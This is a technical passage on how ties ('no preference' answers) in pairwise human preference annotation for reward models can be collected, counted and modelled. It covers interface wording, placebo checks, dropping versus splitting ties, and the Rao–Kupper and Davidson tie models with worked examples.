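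Offering a tie option is usually better. Developers who want a winner for every pair can still pick one at random for each tie later, but they can't recover ties from forced answers. The placebo trials also suggest that people won't overuse a single tie option, at least when they care about the task. Forcing a choice makes more sense if many annotators judge every pair.

A separate "cannot judge" button, like Christiano and colleagues' "can't tell", keeps unusable answers apart from ties. "Both bad" fits better in a follow-up question because it gives the reason for a tie. A third neutral button on the first screen might also lead more annotators to avoid picking a winner, as the extra options did in Jeon and colleagues' trials. Using a follow-up question avoids the combined label "Both bad / cannot judge" as well.

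### A workable form

The wording of the tie button should cover every kind of tie. "About the same" doesn't suit two very different responses with equally serious faults, and "no preference" may sound like admitting to having no opinion. "Neither is better" avoids both problems.

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Some pairs have a better response and some don't. 'Neither is better' is a correct answer when you find no overall winner." |
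| Question | "Which response is better for this request?" |
| Answers | "Response A" / "Response B" / "Neither is better" |
| Separate button | "I can't judge this pair" |
| After a tie | "What best describes this pair?" |
| Reasons | "Both are good, and any differences don't matter" / "Both are bad" / "Each is better in a different way" / "One may be better, but I can't tell which" |
| After a choice | "What mainly decided it?" |

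Asking why an annotator had no preference can change how the developer uses the tie. *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II* reports a toothpaste test in which 26.1% of a national panel and 20.8% of a local one gave no preference. The response sheets showed that the adults had found no difference, while the children had given no information. The totals counted both as "no preference." Likewise, "both are good" is evidence that the reward difference is small, while "one may be better, but I can't tell which" is much weaker evidence of that.

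The last row of the table keeps the effort equal between ties and choices. If only a tie leads to another question, annotators will soon notice that choosing A or B is faster. At the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, one extra click could matter. If the follow-up takes too long, a developer can ask it after a random tenth of all answers, including both ties and choices. The order of the reasons should also vary at random, so that annotators don't pick the first one by default.

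The main question may also affect how often people choose "no preference". Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, used identical pairs to find consumers who avoided "no preference", and fewer did so when the question was about buying a product instead of liking it. A developer could try a similarly practical question, such as "Which response would you rather use?" This might encourage annotators to ignore trivial differences, but it also changes what they are judging, since a response that is more convenient to use may be less accurate.

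### Checking how annotators use the option

The right share of ties depends on how similar the responses are, so a developer needs some placebo pairs, for which "no preference" is fairly clearly the right answer. Identical texts won't work because annotators would spot them. Two careful paraphrases with the same content, length and layout work better, though they may still differ slightly in quality, so a few real preferences are to be expected. In food tests, the share of preferences varies between product categories, which is a reason to build separate placebo pairs for code, factual questions and casual conversation.

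If annotators choose a winner for most placebo pairs, they are probably underusing the tie option. Another sign is a choice that changes when the same pair returns with the sides swapped. In a related check, *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* tested 208 consumers of fermented milk twice, each time with a different reference sample, and counted a preference that changed with the reference as no preference. If a share g of an annotator's choices are fair coin flips and the rest never change, the two rounds will disagree on g/2 of the pairs, so 15% disagreement suggests that about 30% of the choices were guesses. Annotators also change their minds for other reasons, so this is only a rough estimate.

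To detect overuse of the tie option, a developer can include pairs in which one response contains an obvious error and see how often annotators still answer "Neither is better". Other warning signs are a tie rate that climbs during a session, ties that take much less time than choices, and one annotator who calls far more ties than others do on the same pairs. The developer should check that annotator's reasons before removing them, because a specialist may know that both answers are wrong.

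Removing people who fail a placebo check is rarely practical. If annotators were like the consumers in food tests, it would eliminate 65–80% of them, and those left might value different things from those removed. Clarifying the instructions is easier, and researchers can use the planted pairs to check whether the new instructions have made annotators choose ties too often.

A developer can also test the coin-flip assumption with planted pairs, in which one response has a small but definite flaw. After a random sample of ties on these pairs, the developer asks the annotator, "If you had to pick one, which would it be?" and stores the answer separately from the tie. If the true rate of picking the better response is 61%, as for a leaning annotator at d = 1, about 170 answers give an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from a coin flip. At d = 0.5, the rate is 56%, and the developer would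 need about 600 answers.

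## Dropping ties, splitting them or assigning them at random

A developer can handle recorded ties without changing the Bradley–Terry model by dropping them, counting each one as half a win for each response, or flipping a coin to pick a winner. Some market researchers divide ties in proportion to the stated preferences.

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 40 prefer A, 25 prefer B and 35 call a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best estimate of the reward difference d is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins, so it depends on how the 35 ties are handled.

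| Treatment | Wins for A | Wins for B | Estimate of d | Usual standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 40 | 25 | 0.470 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Split equally | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0.302 | 0.202 | 0.162 |
| Flip coins | 57.5 on average | 42.5 on average | 0.302 on average | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Split in proportion | 61.5 | 38.5 | 0.470 | 0.206 | 0.255 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the developer repeated the study with new annotators. The usual formula, √(1/wins for A + 1/wins for B), treats every win as a separate judgment. The 65 wins that remain after dropping the ties are separate judgments, but half-wins from splitting ties and wins assigned at random are not.

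### What each treatment assumes

Dropping the ties gives log(40/25) = 0.470. This estimate uses only the annotators who had a preference, 62% of whom chose A. A proportional split also gives A 62% of the ties, so the estimate stays the same. But the developer has invented 35 preferences, so the usual standard error falls from 0.255 to 0.206.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate of 0.470 is 1.8 standard errors from zero using the correct standard error, but 2.3 using the understated one, so the invented preferences make an inconclusive result look significant. If the two responses were equally good and 35% of annotators called a tie, a developer who split the ties in proportion would wrongly find a difference in about 11% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

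An equal split gives log(57.5/42.5) = 0.302. It assumes that annotators who called a tie would divide evenly if they had to choose. The Rao–Kupper model instead assumes they would follow a slight leaning. Fitted to these counts, it gives d = 0.347 and implies that about 53% of the tied annotators would pick A, which is much closer to an equal split than to the 62% of a proportional one.

Coin flips give almost the same estimate as an equal split on average, but the flips alone add a standard deviation of about 0.12. Two developers with identical data could easily get estimates of 0.18 and 0.42. In about a quarter of cases, A would win at least 20 of the 35 flips, and the difference would then be significant under the usual test. An equal split avoids this noise without any drawback.

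### How product testers count "no preference"

Market researchers had to make the same choice because most textbooks treat a preference test as having only two outcomes. Baumgardner and Tatham, of Burke Marketing Research, describe three common ways to remove "no preference" answers: splitting them equally, splitting them in proportion, or dropping them. They call the proportional split "especially dangerous" because it can easily show a difference between products that do not differ.

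They recommend a test that keeps all three outcomes. It divides the difference between the share who prefer A and the share who prefer B by √((share for A + share for B) / (n − 1)), where n is the total number of people, including those without a preference. For the 100 annotators, the result is 0.15 / √(0.65/99), or about 1.85, almost the same as after dropping the ties.

Baumgardner and Tatham also dislike the equal split, because it makes the test less sensitive and because they feel uncomfortable making up an answer for a consumer. But the loss of sensitivity comes from using the usual formula for the standard error. With that formula, the estimate of 0.302 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. With the correct formula, it is 1.9 standard errors from zero, about the same as after dropping the ties. Baumgardner and Tatham mention in a note that the correct variance after a split is more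 complex than the usual formula.

The standards body ASTM also converts three outcomes into two in its guide for advertising claims. According to Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, current and earlier editions redistribute the "no preference" answers for claims that a product is superior, unsurpassed or equivalent. A "no preference" answer does not support "superior" but is consistent with "unsurpassed", so a treatment that suits one claim may not suit another.

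Researchers who compare AI models have the same problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties and describes this as a best case, since a tie doesn't indicate which model is better. Lee's rule of thumb is that detecting a difference with 90% power at the 5% level takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the share of judgments favoring one model minus 0.5. In the example, δ is 0.115 after dropping ties, so the comparison needs about 200 judgments with a winner. If 35% of comparisons are ties, getting that many takes about 300 comparisons.

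Lee found that other ways of counting ties shrink the margin and increase the number of judgments required, but part of that increase may come from the rule of thumb. An equal split reduces δ to 0.075, and the rule then requires about 470 comparisons. However, the rule assumes that every judgment is a full win or loss. Counting ties as half-wins lowers the variance, and with the actual variance the requirement falls back to about 300.

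Researchers still commonly split ties equally when they report results. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), for example, computes a win rate as wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of prompts. By this measure, A has a win rate of 57.5%. A reader can't tell from that number alone whether a third of the comparisons were ties or none were.

### The 0.5 label

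A developer can split ties equally even if only one annotator judged each pair. The training target for "A is better" is normally 1 or 0, and for a tied pair the developer sets it to 0.5. This is a soft label, a target that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It gives the same loss as the half-and-half label that Christiano and colleagues used:

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The total loss for all 100 annotators is −57.5 log σ(d) − 42.5 log σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.575, or d = 0.302. The soft label and the equal split are therefore equivalent.

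For a single tied pair, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − ½. The table compares how strongly one tie pulls d toward zero with how strongly one win for A pushes it in the other direction.

| d | Pull of a tie toward zero | Push of a win for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A tie has no effect on a pair the model already scores equally. But if the model puts A ahead by 2, a tie pulls the scores together about three times as hard as another win for A pushes them apart. A mistaken tie can therefore do real damage to a pair the model had ranked correctly.

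OpenAI gave ties a soft label of 50% in *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions by browsing the web. People scored each answer from −1 to 1 for the strength of their preference. To train the reward model, the developers treated a score of 0 as a tie and reduced every other score to its sign, so even a very slight preference counted as a full win.

Ties also change how a developer should read the training loss, because the loss for a tied pair is at least log 2, or 0.693, which it reaches at d = 0. If 35% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.24. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used this lower bound to monitor reward models for video games. In the racing game Enduro, the loss stayed at more than four times the lower bound, yet the agent learned to play well. The reward model had learned to recognize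 important events such as crashes, but it didn't reproduce many preferences between similar clips.

Some training software accepts only a winner and a loser for each pair. A developer can get the same loss by entering each tied pair twice, once with A as the winner and once with B, and giving each copy half the normal weight. If each copy had full weight, the 35 ties would count as 70 comparisons, and the estimate would fall to log(75/60) = 0.223.

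Giving a tie a target of 0.5 assumes that either response is equally likely to be preferred. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other, which a developer could get from several raters' votes. If seven out of ten prefer A, the label is 0.7. A single "tie" answer is much weaker evidence that the true probability is 0.5 than an even split among several raters, because the annotator may have missed a difference that most other people would notice.

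### What AI developers do with ties

Christiano and colleagues left out only the pairs that their contractors couldn't compare, but language model developers have since often discarded ties as well. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use preference data, quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers left out ties and the weakest preferences and counted all other comparisons equally.

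In the best-known example, Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators had no tie option, although researchers sometimes cite it as a case of discarding ties. Annotators marked the response they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other. For both its reward model and DPO, Meta trained on the pairs with the two stronger labels and discarded "samples with similar responses". An annotator who saw no difference would presumably have chosen "marginally better", so the filter removed forced choices along with small but real preferences.

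Other developers avoid most ties when they build the pairs. Lambert describes pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, as in the dataset UltraFeedback and its successors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of the language model Qwen2, who sampled several responses and paired the ones their reward model scored highest and lowest. Annotators then don't have to mark ties, but the language model also gets no direct training on which differences don't matter.

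Several newer projects still discard ties. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for Nvidia on a six-point scale without a midpoint. They averaged the three votes that agreed most and rounded the result to a whole number. Some pairs rounded to 0 because annotators slightly preferred different responses, so even a two-to-one majority could become a tie. The researchers published these pairs but did not train their reward models on them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of how reward models transfer to new kinds of preferences, removes pairs with equal scores because they don't give a clear preference signal.

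Developers of test sets do the same. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports independently and then discussed their disagreements. If they still couldn't agree, the researchers discarded the item, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages.

Some recent reward models for generated video do use ties. *SoliReward* (2025) trains on ties between two good videos but not between two bad ones, because two videos with deformed figures may not be equally deformed. *Reward Lightning* (2026) keeps all ties and uses a model with a tie outcome, on the grounds that a plain Bradley–Terry model often assigns sizeable reward differences to tied pairs.

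### Experiments with simple treatments

Few experiments compare the simple treatments directly. *RENEW* (2026) does so for world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. A program marked the prediction with the smaller error in each pair as preferred. If the errors were identical, the researchers either excluded the pair or gave it a label of 0.5. They tested both options in three puzzle-like environments, with the RENEW method and a simpler baseline.

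The effect was small and inconsistent. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered the baseline's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085. The confidence intervals overlapped in all six comparisons. These ties were exact, with no difference for an annotator to overlook, which should have favored the 0.5 label. Human ties are less reliable, so results with them could differ in either direction.

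There is better evidence against labeling one response in a tie as the outright winner. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and paired the two with the closest scores as a tie, labeling the higher-scoring one the winner. Adding these ties to the training data for ordinary DPO produced a model that translated worse, and stayed closer to its reference model, than one trained on clear preferences alone.

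Ordinary DPO did worse with the winners in this experiment even though each had a slightly higher score, so randomly chosen winners would probably have done no better. Breaking ties by a rule carries another risk. In the audit described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. That is a sensible way to choose between two correct answers, but if a developer used such choices as full wins in training, the reward model could learn to overvalue style, because the label doesn't show that style was only a tiebreaker.

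### What dropping loses

Dropping ties can make rare preferences look common. Suppose that, of another 100 annotators, 8 prefer A, 5 prefer B and 87 call a tie. The ratio of wins is the same as before, so dropping the ties still gives d = 0.470, although most annotators found neither response better. Splitting the ties equally gives log(51.5/48.5), or about 0.06. The estimate from splitting is more useful if the developer wants reward differences to reflect how much a typical user would care.

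Dropping ties also changes which prompts the reward model learns from. Tang and colleagues found more draws on very easy and highly objective questions, so a dataset without ties will contain fewer of these questions. In HelpSteer3-Preference, votes cluster around 0 on multilingual prompts and around 2 in either direction on general, scientific and coding prompts, so removing the zeros discards a larger share of the multilingual data. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The multilingual prompts may have been easier. Alternatively, a different company supplied the annotators for the other prompts and may have trained them to give stronger judgments, in which case the share of prompts removed depends partly on annotator training.

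A model trained without ties also has no examples of responses that should get similar scores. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on clear preferences only, it gave one of two nearly equal translations a probability of winning close to 100% in most tied pairs. It favored the first translation in some pairs and the second in others, so the average reward difference was close to zero despite these confident predictions. An automatic measure identified the ties, so human annotators might have had a preference in some of these pairs.

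### Choosing a treatment

An equal split loses information too, because it gives "equally good" and "I can't tell" the same label. Suppose 20 of the 35 annotators who called a tie thought the responses were equal, and 15 couldn't judge them. The developer should split the first 20 and drop the other 15, which gives log(50/35) = 0.357. Without the annotators' reasons, the developer can only drop all 35, which gives 0.470, or split all 35, which gives 0.302.

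If ties mostly come from people who couldn't judge, dropping them is better than labeling them 0.5, which would pull a correct proof and a flawed one toward the same score. Dropping also works well for testing whether one response is preferred at all, provided the developer reports the share of ties. When annotators have said that two responses are equally good, the 0.5 label is better because it correctly trains the reward model to score them equally. For two bad responses, the choice depends on whether they are equally bad. If nobody knows, the reasoning in SoliReward supports leaving the pair out.

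Assigning ties at random is hard to justify when the software accepts soft labels or weighted pairs. Splitting ties proportionally has no advantage over dropping them, and it makes the results look more certain than they are. Whichever treatment developers choose for training, they should keep the original answers in the stored data, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, so that others can count them differently.

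## Bradley–Terry models with a tie outcome

Dropping or splitting ties leaves the Bradley–Terry model with only two outcomes. Statisticians have extended it in two ways to include ties as a third. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published a model in which annotators fail to notice small differences. In 1970, Roger Davidson published one in which allowing ties doesn't change the odds of one response beating the other. Each adds one parameter that sets how common ties are. The two models often predict similar tie rates but can give quite different reward differences for the same votes.

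### The Rao–Kupper model

Rao and Kupper assumed that an annotator perceives the reward difference d plus logistic noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks A whenever this sum is positive, which happens with probability σ(d).

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, writes this chance as an area under the logistic curve. Rao and Kupper moved the edge of that area. Their annotator picks A only if the perceived difference is above a threshold α, picks B only if it is below −α, and calls a tie in between. For A to win, the noise must exceed α − d, which happens with probability σ(d − α). The same reasoning gives B's chance, and the tie gets what remains:

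P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = σ(d + α) − σ(d − α)

With θ = e^α, the same probabilities in terms of the strengths are

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + θ p_B)

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_B + θ p_A)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) p_A p_B / [(p_A + θ p_B)(p_B + θ p_A)]

In effect, A has to beat an opponent θ times as strong as B to win outright. When θ = 1, the threshold α is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal responses each win with probability 1/(1 + θ), so they tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). If equal responses tie half the time, θ is 3 and α is about 1.10, in the same units as the reward difference.

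### The Davidson model

Davidson started from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. When a comparison allows ties, the axiom requires the ratio of A's winning probability to B's to equal the ratio of their strengths, p_A/p_B. The two winning probabilities must therefore be k·p_A and k·p_B, with the same multiplier k.

The axiom doesn't determine how often ties occur. Davidson made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives ν·k·√(p_A p_B). The three probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes k:

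P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

P(tie) = ν√(p_A p_B) / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

Dividing through by √(p_A p_B) shows that the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν. If the responses are equally strong (d = 0), the ratio is 1 : 1 : ν, so they tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). When ν = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

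Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that a geometric mean has the same units as the strengths, so ν is a pure number. An arithmetic mean also has these units, but it would give every pair the same tie probability, however unequal the responses. With the geometric mean, ties become less likely as the strengths move apart. Other formulas would do this too, so Davidson's rule is a convenient choice and does not follow from the axiom.

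Notation differs between works, so a parameter copied from one may not fit another's formula. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where Davidson's formula above has ν. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for fitting these models, puts ν on a logarithmic scale, so 0 means that equal items tie a third of the time. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) writes θ as 1 + e^α, so its α is not the threshold. The table gives the parameter value in each notation when equal responses tie half the time.

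| Notation | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas above | θ = 3, α = 1.10 | ν = 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | ν = 3 | ν = 1 |
| *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* | — | ν = 0.69 |
| *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions* | α = 0.69 | ν = 2 |

### Two answers from the same votes

Take the 100 annotators of whom 40 preferred A, 25 preferred B and 35 called a tie. To fit the Rao–Kupper model, set σ(d − α) = 0.40 and σ(−d − α) = 0.25. Inverting the logistic function gives

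d − α = log(0.40/0.60) = −0.405

−d − α = log(0.25/0.75) = −1.099

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2d = 0.693, so d = 0.347. Adding them gives α = 0.752, so θ = 2.12.

The Davidson model is simpler to fit. The parameter d is the log of the ratio of wins, log(40/25) = 0.470, and ν is the number of ties divided by the geometric mean of the wins, 35/√(40 × 25) = 1.11.

| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
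|---|---|---|
| Reward difference d | 0.347 | 0.470 |
| Standard error of d | 0.187 | 0.255 |
| Tie parameter | θ = 2.12 | ν = 1.11 |
| Tie rate for equal responses | 35.9% | 35.6% |

Each model has two parameters and the three counts contain only two free proportions, so both models reproduce the counts exactly, and one pair isn't enough to tell which model is right. The evidence that A is better is also about equally strong in both, with d between 1.8 and 1.9 standard errors from zero.

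For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same estimate of d as dropping the ties. When a comparison doesn't end in a tie, A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The ties contain no information about d because ν can be set to match any number of them.

In the Rao–Kupper model, the odds among the untied votes overstate the difference in strength. At d = 0.347, A would get 58.6 of 100 votes if annotators had no tie option and followed their perceived difference. Adding the tie option removes 18.6 of A's votes (32%) and 16.4 of B's (40%). B loses a larger share because more of the weaker response's votes come from perceived differences close to zero. Under Davidson's model, ties remove 35% of each response's votes.

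The disagreement is therefore about where ties come from. A developer could test this by removing the tie option for a random half of the annotators. If these annotators follow Luce's axiom, 61.5% should pick A, compared with 58.6% if they have a Rao–Kupper threshold and follow their leanings. Telling these shares apart would take more than 2,000 forced votes on this pair, even if the developer knew both predictions exactly. In Presser and Schuman's surveys, the midpoint drew evenly from both sides, which looks more like Davidson's model. But a survey midpoint separates people with different opinions, which isn't the same as one annotator's uncertainty about two texts.

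The models also differ in how fast ties become rarer. In the table, both models use the parameters fitted above, and the pairs are matched by the share of untied votes that go to A.

| A's share of untied votes | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 36% |
| 75% | 31% | 32% |
| 90% | 20% | 25% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% |

The tie models are almost indistinguishable on close pairs, so a developer who wants to compare their fit needs pairs with a clear winner. This is one reason not to collect ties only on close pairs.

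### What ties add across many pairs

When many pairs share one tie parameter, ties start to affect the scores. Suppose the rest of a dataset has fixed θ at 2.12 or ν at 1.11, and a new pair gets eight votes for A, none for B and two ties. Dropping the ties leaves eight wins out of eight, so the Bradley–Terry estimate of d is infinite. The Rao–Kupper model gives d = 2.2 and the Davidson model gives d = 3.6. These estimates are finite because two ties would be very unlikely if A were overwhelmingly better. Both imply that A should win slightly more than 80% of the votes, but the two models put reward differences on different scales, so a developer should compare their predictions and not their values of d.

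The benefit of keeping ties grows with the gap between the two responses. In the Davidson model with ν = 1.11, keeping the ties is worth about as much as collecting 9% more votes when d = 1, 36% more when d = 2 and 86% more when d = 3. Keeping them adds nothing at d = 0, because the tie rate peaks there and hardly changes with small changes in d. Ties also can't show which response is better, since the tie probability is the same for d and −d.

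Early work on ties used a set of typewriter ribbons as its standard example. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reprints the results of a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared every pair of five ribbons on a seven-point scale. Merging the three degrees of preference for each ribbon in a pair gives wins, ties and losses. The last column shows the scores, which average zero, from a Davidson model fitted to these totals.

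| Ribbon | Wins | Ties | Losses | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 17 | 22 | 179 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 62 | 17 | 41 | 141 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 57 | 17 | 46 | 131 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 41 | 21 | 58 | 103 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 90 | 46 | −1.46 |

In the points column, a win counts for two points and a tie for one. When every item meets every other item equally often, as here, Davidson's scores rank the items in the same order as the points, whatever the value of ν.

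The fit gives ν = 0.40, so two equal ribbons would tie 17% of the time. The model predicts 5.0 ties in 30 votes for ribbons 1 and 5, the closest pair, and 2.8 for ribbons 3 and 4, the most unequal pair. The observed counts were close, at 4 and 3, but a flat tie rate of 14% for every pair would fit almost as well. Thirty votes per pair are too few to show whether ties become rarer as d grows.

Davidson's model also extends to comparisons of more than two responses. If annotators pick the best of three responses and may name joint winners, there are seven possible outcomes. Firth and colleagues make the probability of a joint win proportional to the geometric mean of the winners' strengths, with separate tie parameters for two-way and three-way ties. Developers can then use rankings with ties without breaking them into pairs.

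### How forced choices shrink the reward difference

Liu and colleagues derived the size of the error that a plain Bradley–Terry model makes when annotators have no tie option. They assume that the Rao–Kupper model describes how annotators perceive pairs. They also assume that an annotator who would have called a tie flips a fair coin. The share of votes for A is then P(A wins) + ½ P(tie), and with unlimited data the Bradley–Terry model chooses its estimate d̂ so that σ(d̂) equals this share. Solving for d̂ gives

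d̂ = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ]

The logarithm has the opposite sign to d, so the estimate is always too close to zero. For θ = 3 and d = 1, A wins 47.5% of the votes outright and B wins 10.9%. Splitting the remaining 41.5% equally gives A 68.3% in total, which corresponds to d̂ = 0.77.

| True d | Estimate, θ = 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
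| 2 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. Relative to d, the error is largest for close pairs, where the estimate is about a quarter too low at θ = 3. For the 100 votes, with θ = 2.12 and d = 0.347, the formula gives exactly the 0.302 that a developer gets from counting each tie as half a win for each response.

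More data can't remove this error, because it comes from the model. Its practical importance is less clear, since the order of the responses stays correct. In RLHF, the trained language model depends on the reward divided by β, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a developer can offset a uniform shrinkage by lowering β. For θ = 3, the shrinkage is fairly uniform, with the estimate retaining between 75% and 90% of d over the range in the table, so a lower β would correct much of it.

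Liu and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with a known reward function. They trained two identical networks, one on data with ties and one on data with the ties replaced by coin flips. Training with ties reduced the average error in the reward difference by 0.021 for θ = 2, 0.024 for θ = 5 and 0.035 for θ = 10. These gains are much smaller than the formula might suggest, since it gives an error of 0.64 for θ = 10 and d = 1. The simulated rewards may have been close together, or other training errors may have hidden most of the effect.

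For a given θ, each value of d̂ corresponds to one value of d, so a developer who knows θ can reverse the shrinkage. But the recovered difference depends heavily on θ. An estimate of 0.77 corresponds to a true difference of 0.86 if θ is 2, 1.00 if θ is 3 and about 1.3 if θ is 5.

The shrinkage occurs only if annotators break ties by coin flip, and its size depends on the Rao–Kupper model being right. If the Davidson model is true instead, with ν = 2 so that equal responses again tie half the time, the estimate is exactly d/2 and the error grows without limit as d increases. Part of this difference arises because the two models measure d on different scales.

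### Estimating the parameters

Developers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores and the tie parameter that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In the Davidson model, P(tie) equals ν times the square root of P(A wins) × P(B wins), so for a fixed ν, a tie affects the scores as much as half a win for each response. In the Rao–Kupper model, P(tie) equals (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins), so for a fixed θ, a tie counts as one whole win for each. This larger weight doesn't mean that the Rao–Kupper model gets more information from the data, because the two models also calculate the probability of a win differently.

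The Davidson model is easy to fit because it counts a tie as half a win for each item. At the maximum likelihood estimates, each item's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal the observed total, and the expected number of ties overall equals the observed number. Standard software for log-linear models can solve these equations. Agresti describes the Rao–Kupper model as a cumulative logit model with three ordered categories, which standard statistical packages can also fit.

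In a reward model, a network computes the strengths from the text, so the developer trains the network and the tie parameter θ together by gradient descent. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions* does this for search ranking, where the strength depends on features of each document. Writing θ as 1 plus an exponential keeps it above 1 during training, as the tie model requires.

*Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) objects to estimating the strengths and the tie parameter together, as Davidson did. It recommends fitting the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating the tie parameter, which controls how readily draws occur. This prevents a wrong assumption about ties from distorting the strengths, but it loses some of the information that the tie rate gives a joint model about the size of differences in strength.

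Small datasets can leave some scores without a finite estimate. Bradley gives the example of two items that win every comparison against two others, which puts the estimates at the edge of their possible range. Ties can help, as with the eight wins and two ties above, but not always. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a penalty to both tie models that guarantees a single finite solution. In a Bayesian version, a prior on the scores can have a similar effect, and the analyst can also put a prior on the tie parameter.

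Theory supports both models when there are enough comparisons. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) treats the tie parameter as fixed and gives conditions under which the estimated scores approach the true ones, even if each item is compared with only a small share of the others. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) shows that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. These results assume that each item has its own score and that chains of comparisons link the items. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are no such chains, and the accuracy of the scores depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

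The 30 secretaries each compared all ten pairs of ribbons, and answers from the same person may not be independent. Agresti notes that the scores still approach the right values in large samples if the model holds, but that the usual standard errors are wrong. A developer with 50,000 votes from 40 annotators can correct the standard errors by resampling whole annotators instead of single votes.

### The version with normal noise

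The tie threshold predates Rao and Kupper's paper. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David published a version in 1960 based on the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses normal instead of logistic noise. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, sets out the same idea and argues that forbidding ties amounts to assuming that a judge can perceive every difference, however small.

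Let δ be the difference between the two items and τ the threshold, both in units of the noise's standard deviation. Then

P(A wins) = Φ(δ − τ), P(B wins) = Φ(−δ − τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the remaining probability goes to the tie. For the 100 annotators, this gives δ = 0.21 and τ = 0.46. Logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so the Rao–Kupper estimates in the same units are 0.19 and 0.41. The implied tie rate for equal responses is 35.7%, between those of the other two models.

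The thesis fits its model by weighted least squares, after a transformation that simplifies the calculation. Modern software can use maximum likelihood instead. Bradley considers the normal and logistic models very similar in practice and prefers the logistic one because it has more extensions. The logistic model has a further advantage for reward models, since their standard loss already uses σ.

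### Letting the tie parameter vary

*A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes the threshold as a judge's inability to tell two items apart. If so, the threshold should differ between annotators. A developer can give each annotator k a threshold α_k, so that A wins with probability σ(d − α_k). The table compares a decisive annotator with a cautious one.

| | Ties at d = 0 | Ties at d = 1 | Ties at d = 2 |
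|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive (α = 0.5) | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Cautious (α = 2) | 76% | 68% | 48% |

A tie from the decisive annotator is stronger evidence that the responses are close, because that annotator's tie rate falls by more than half between d = 0 and d = 2, while the cautious annotator's falls by about a third.

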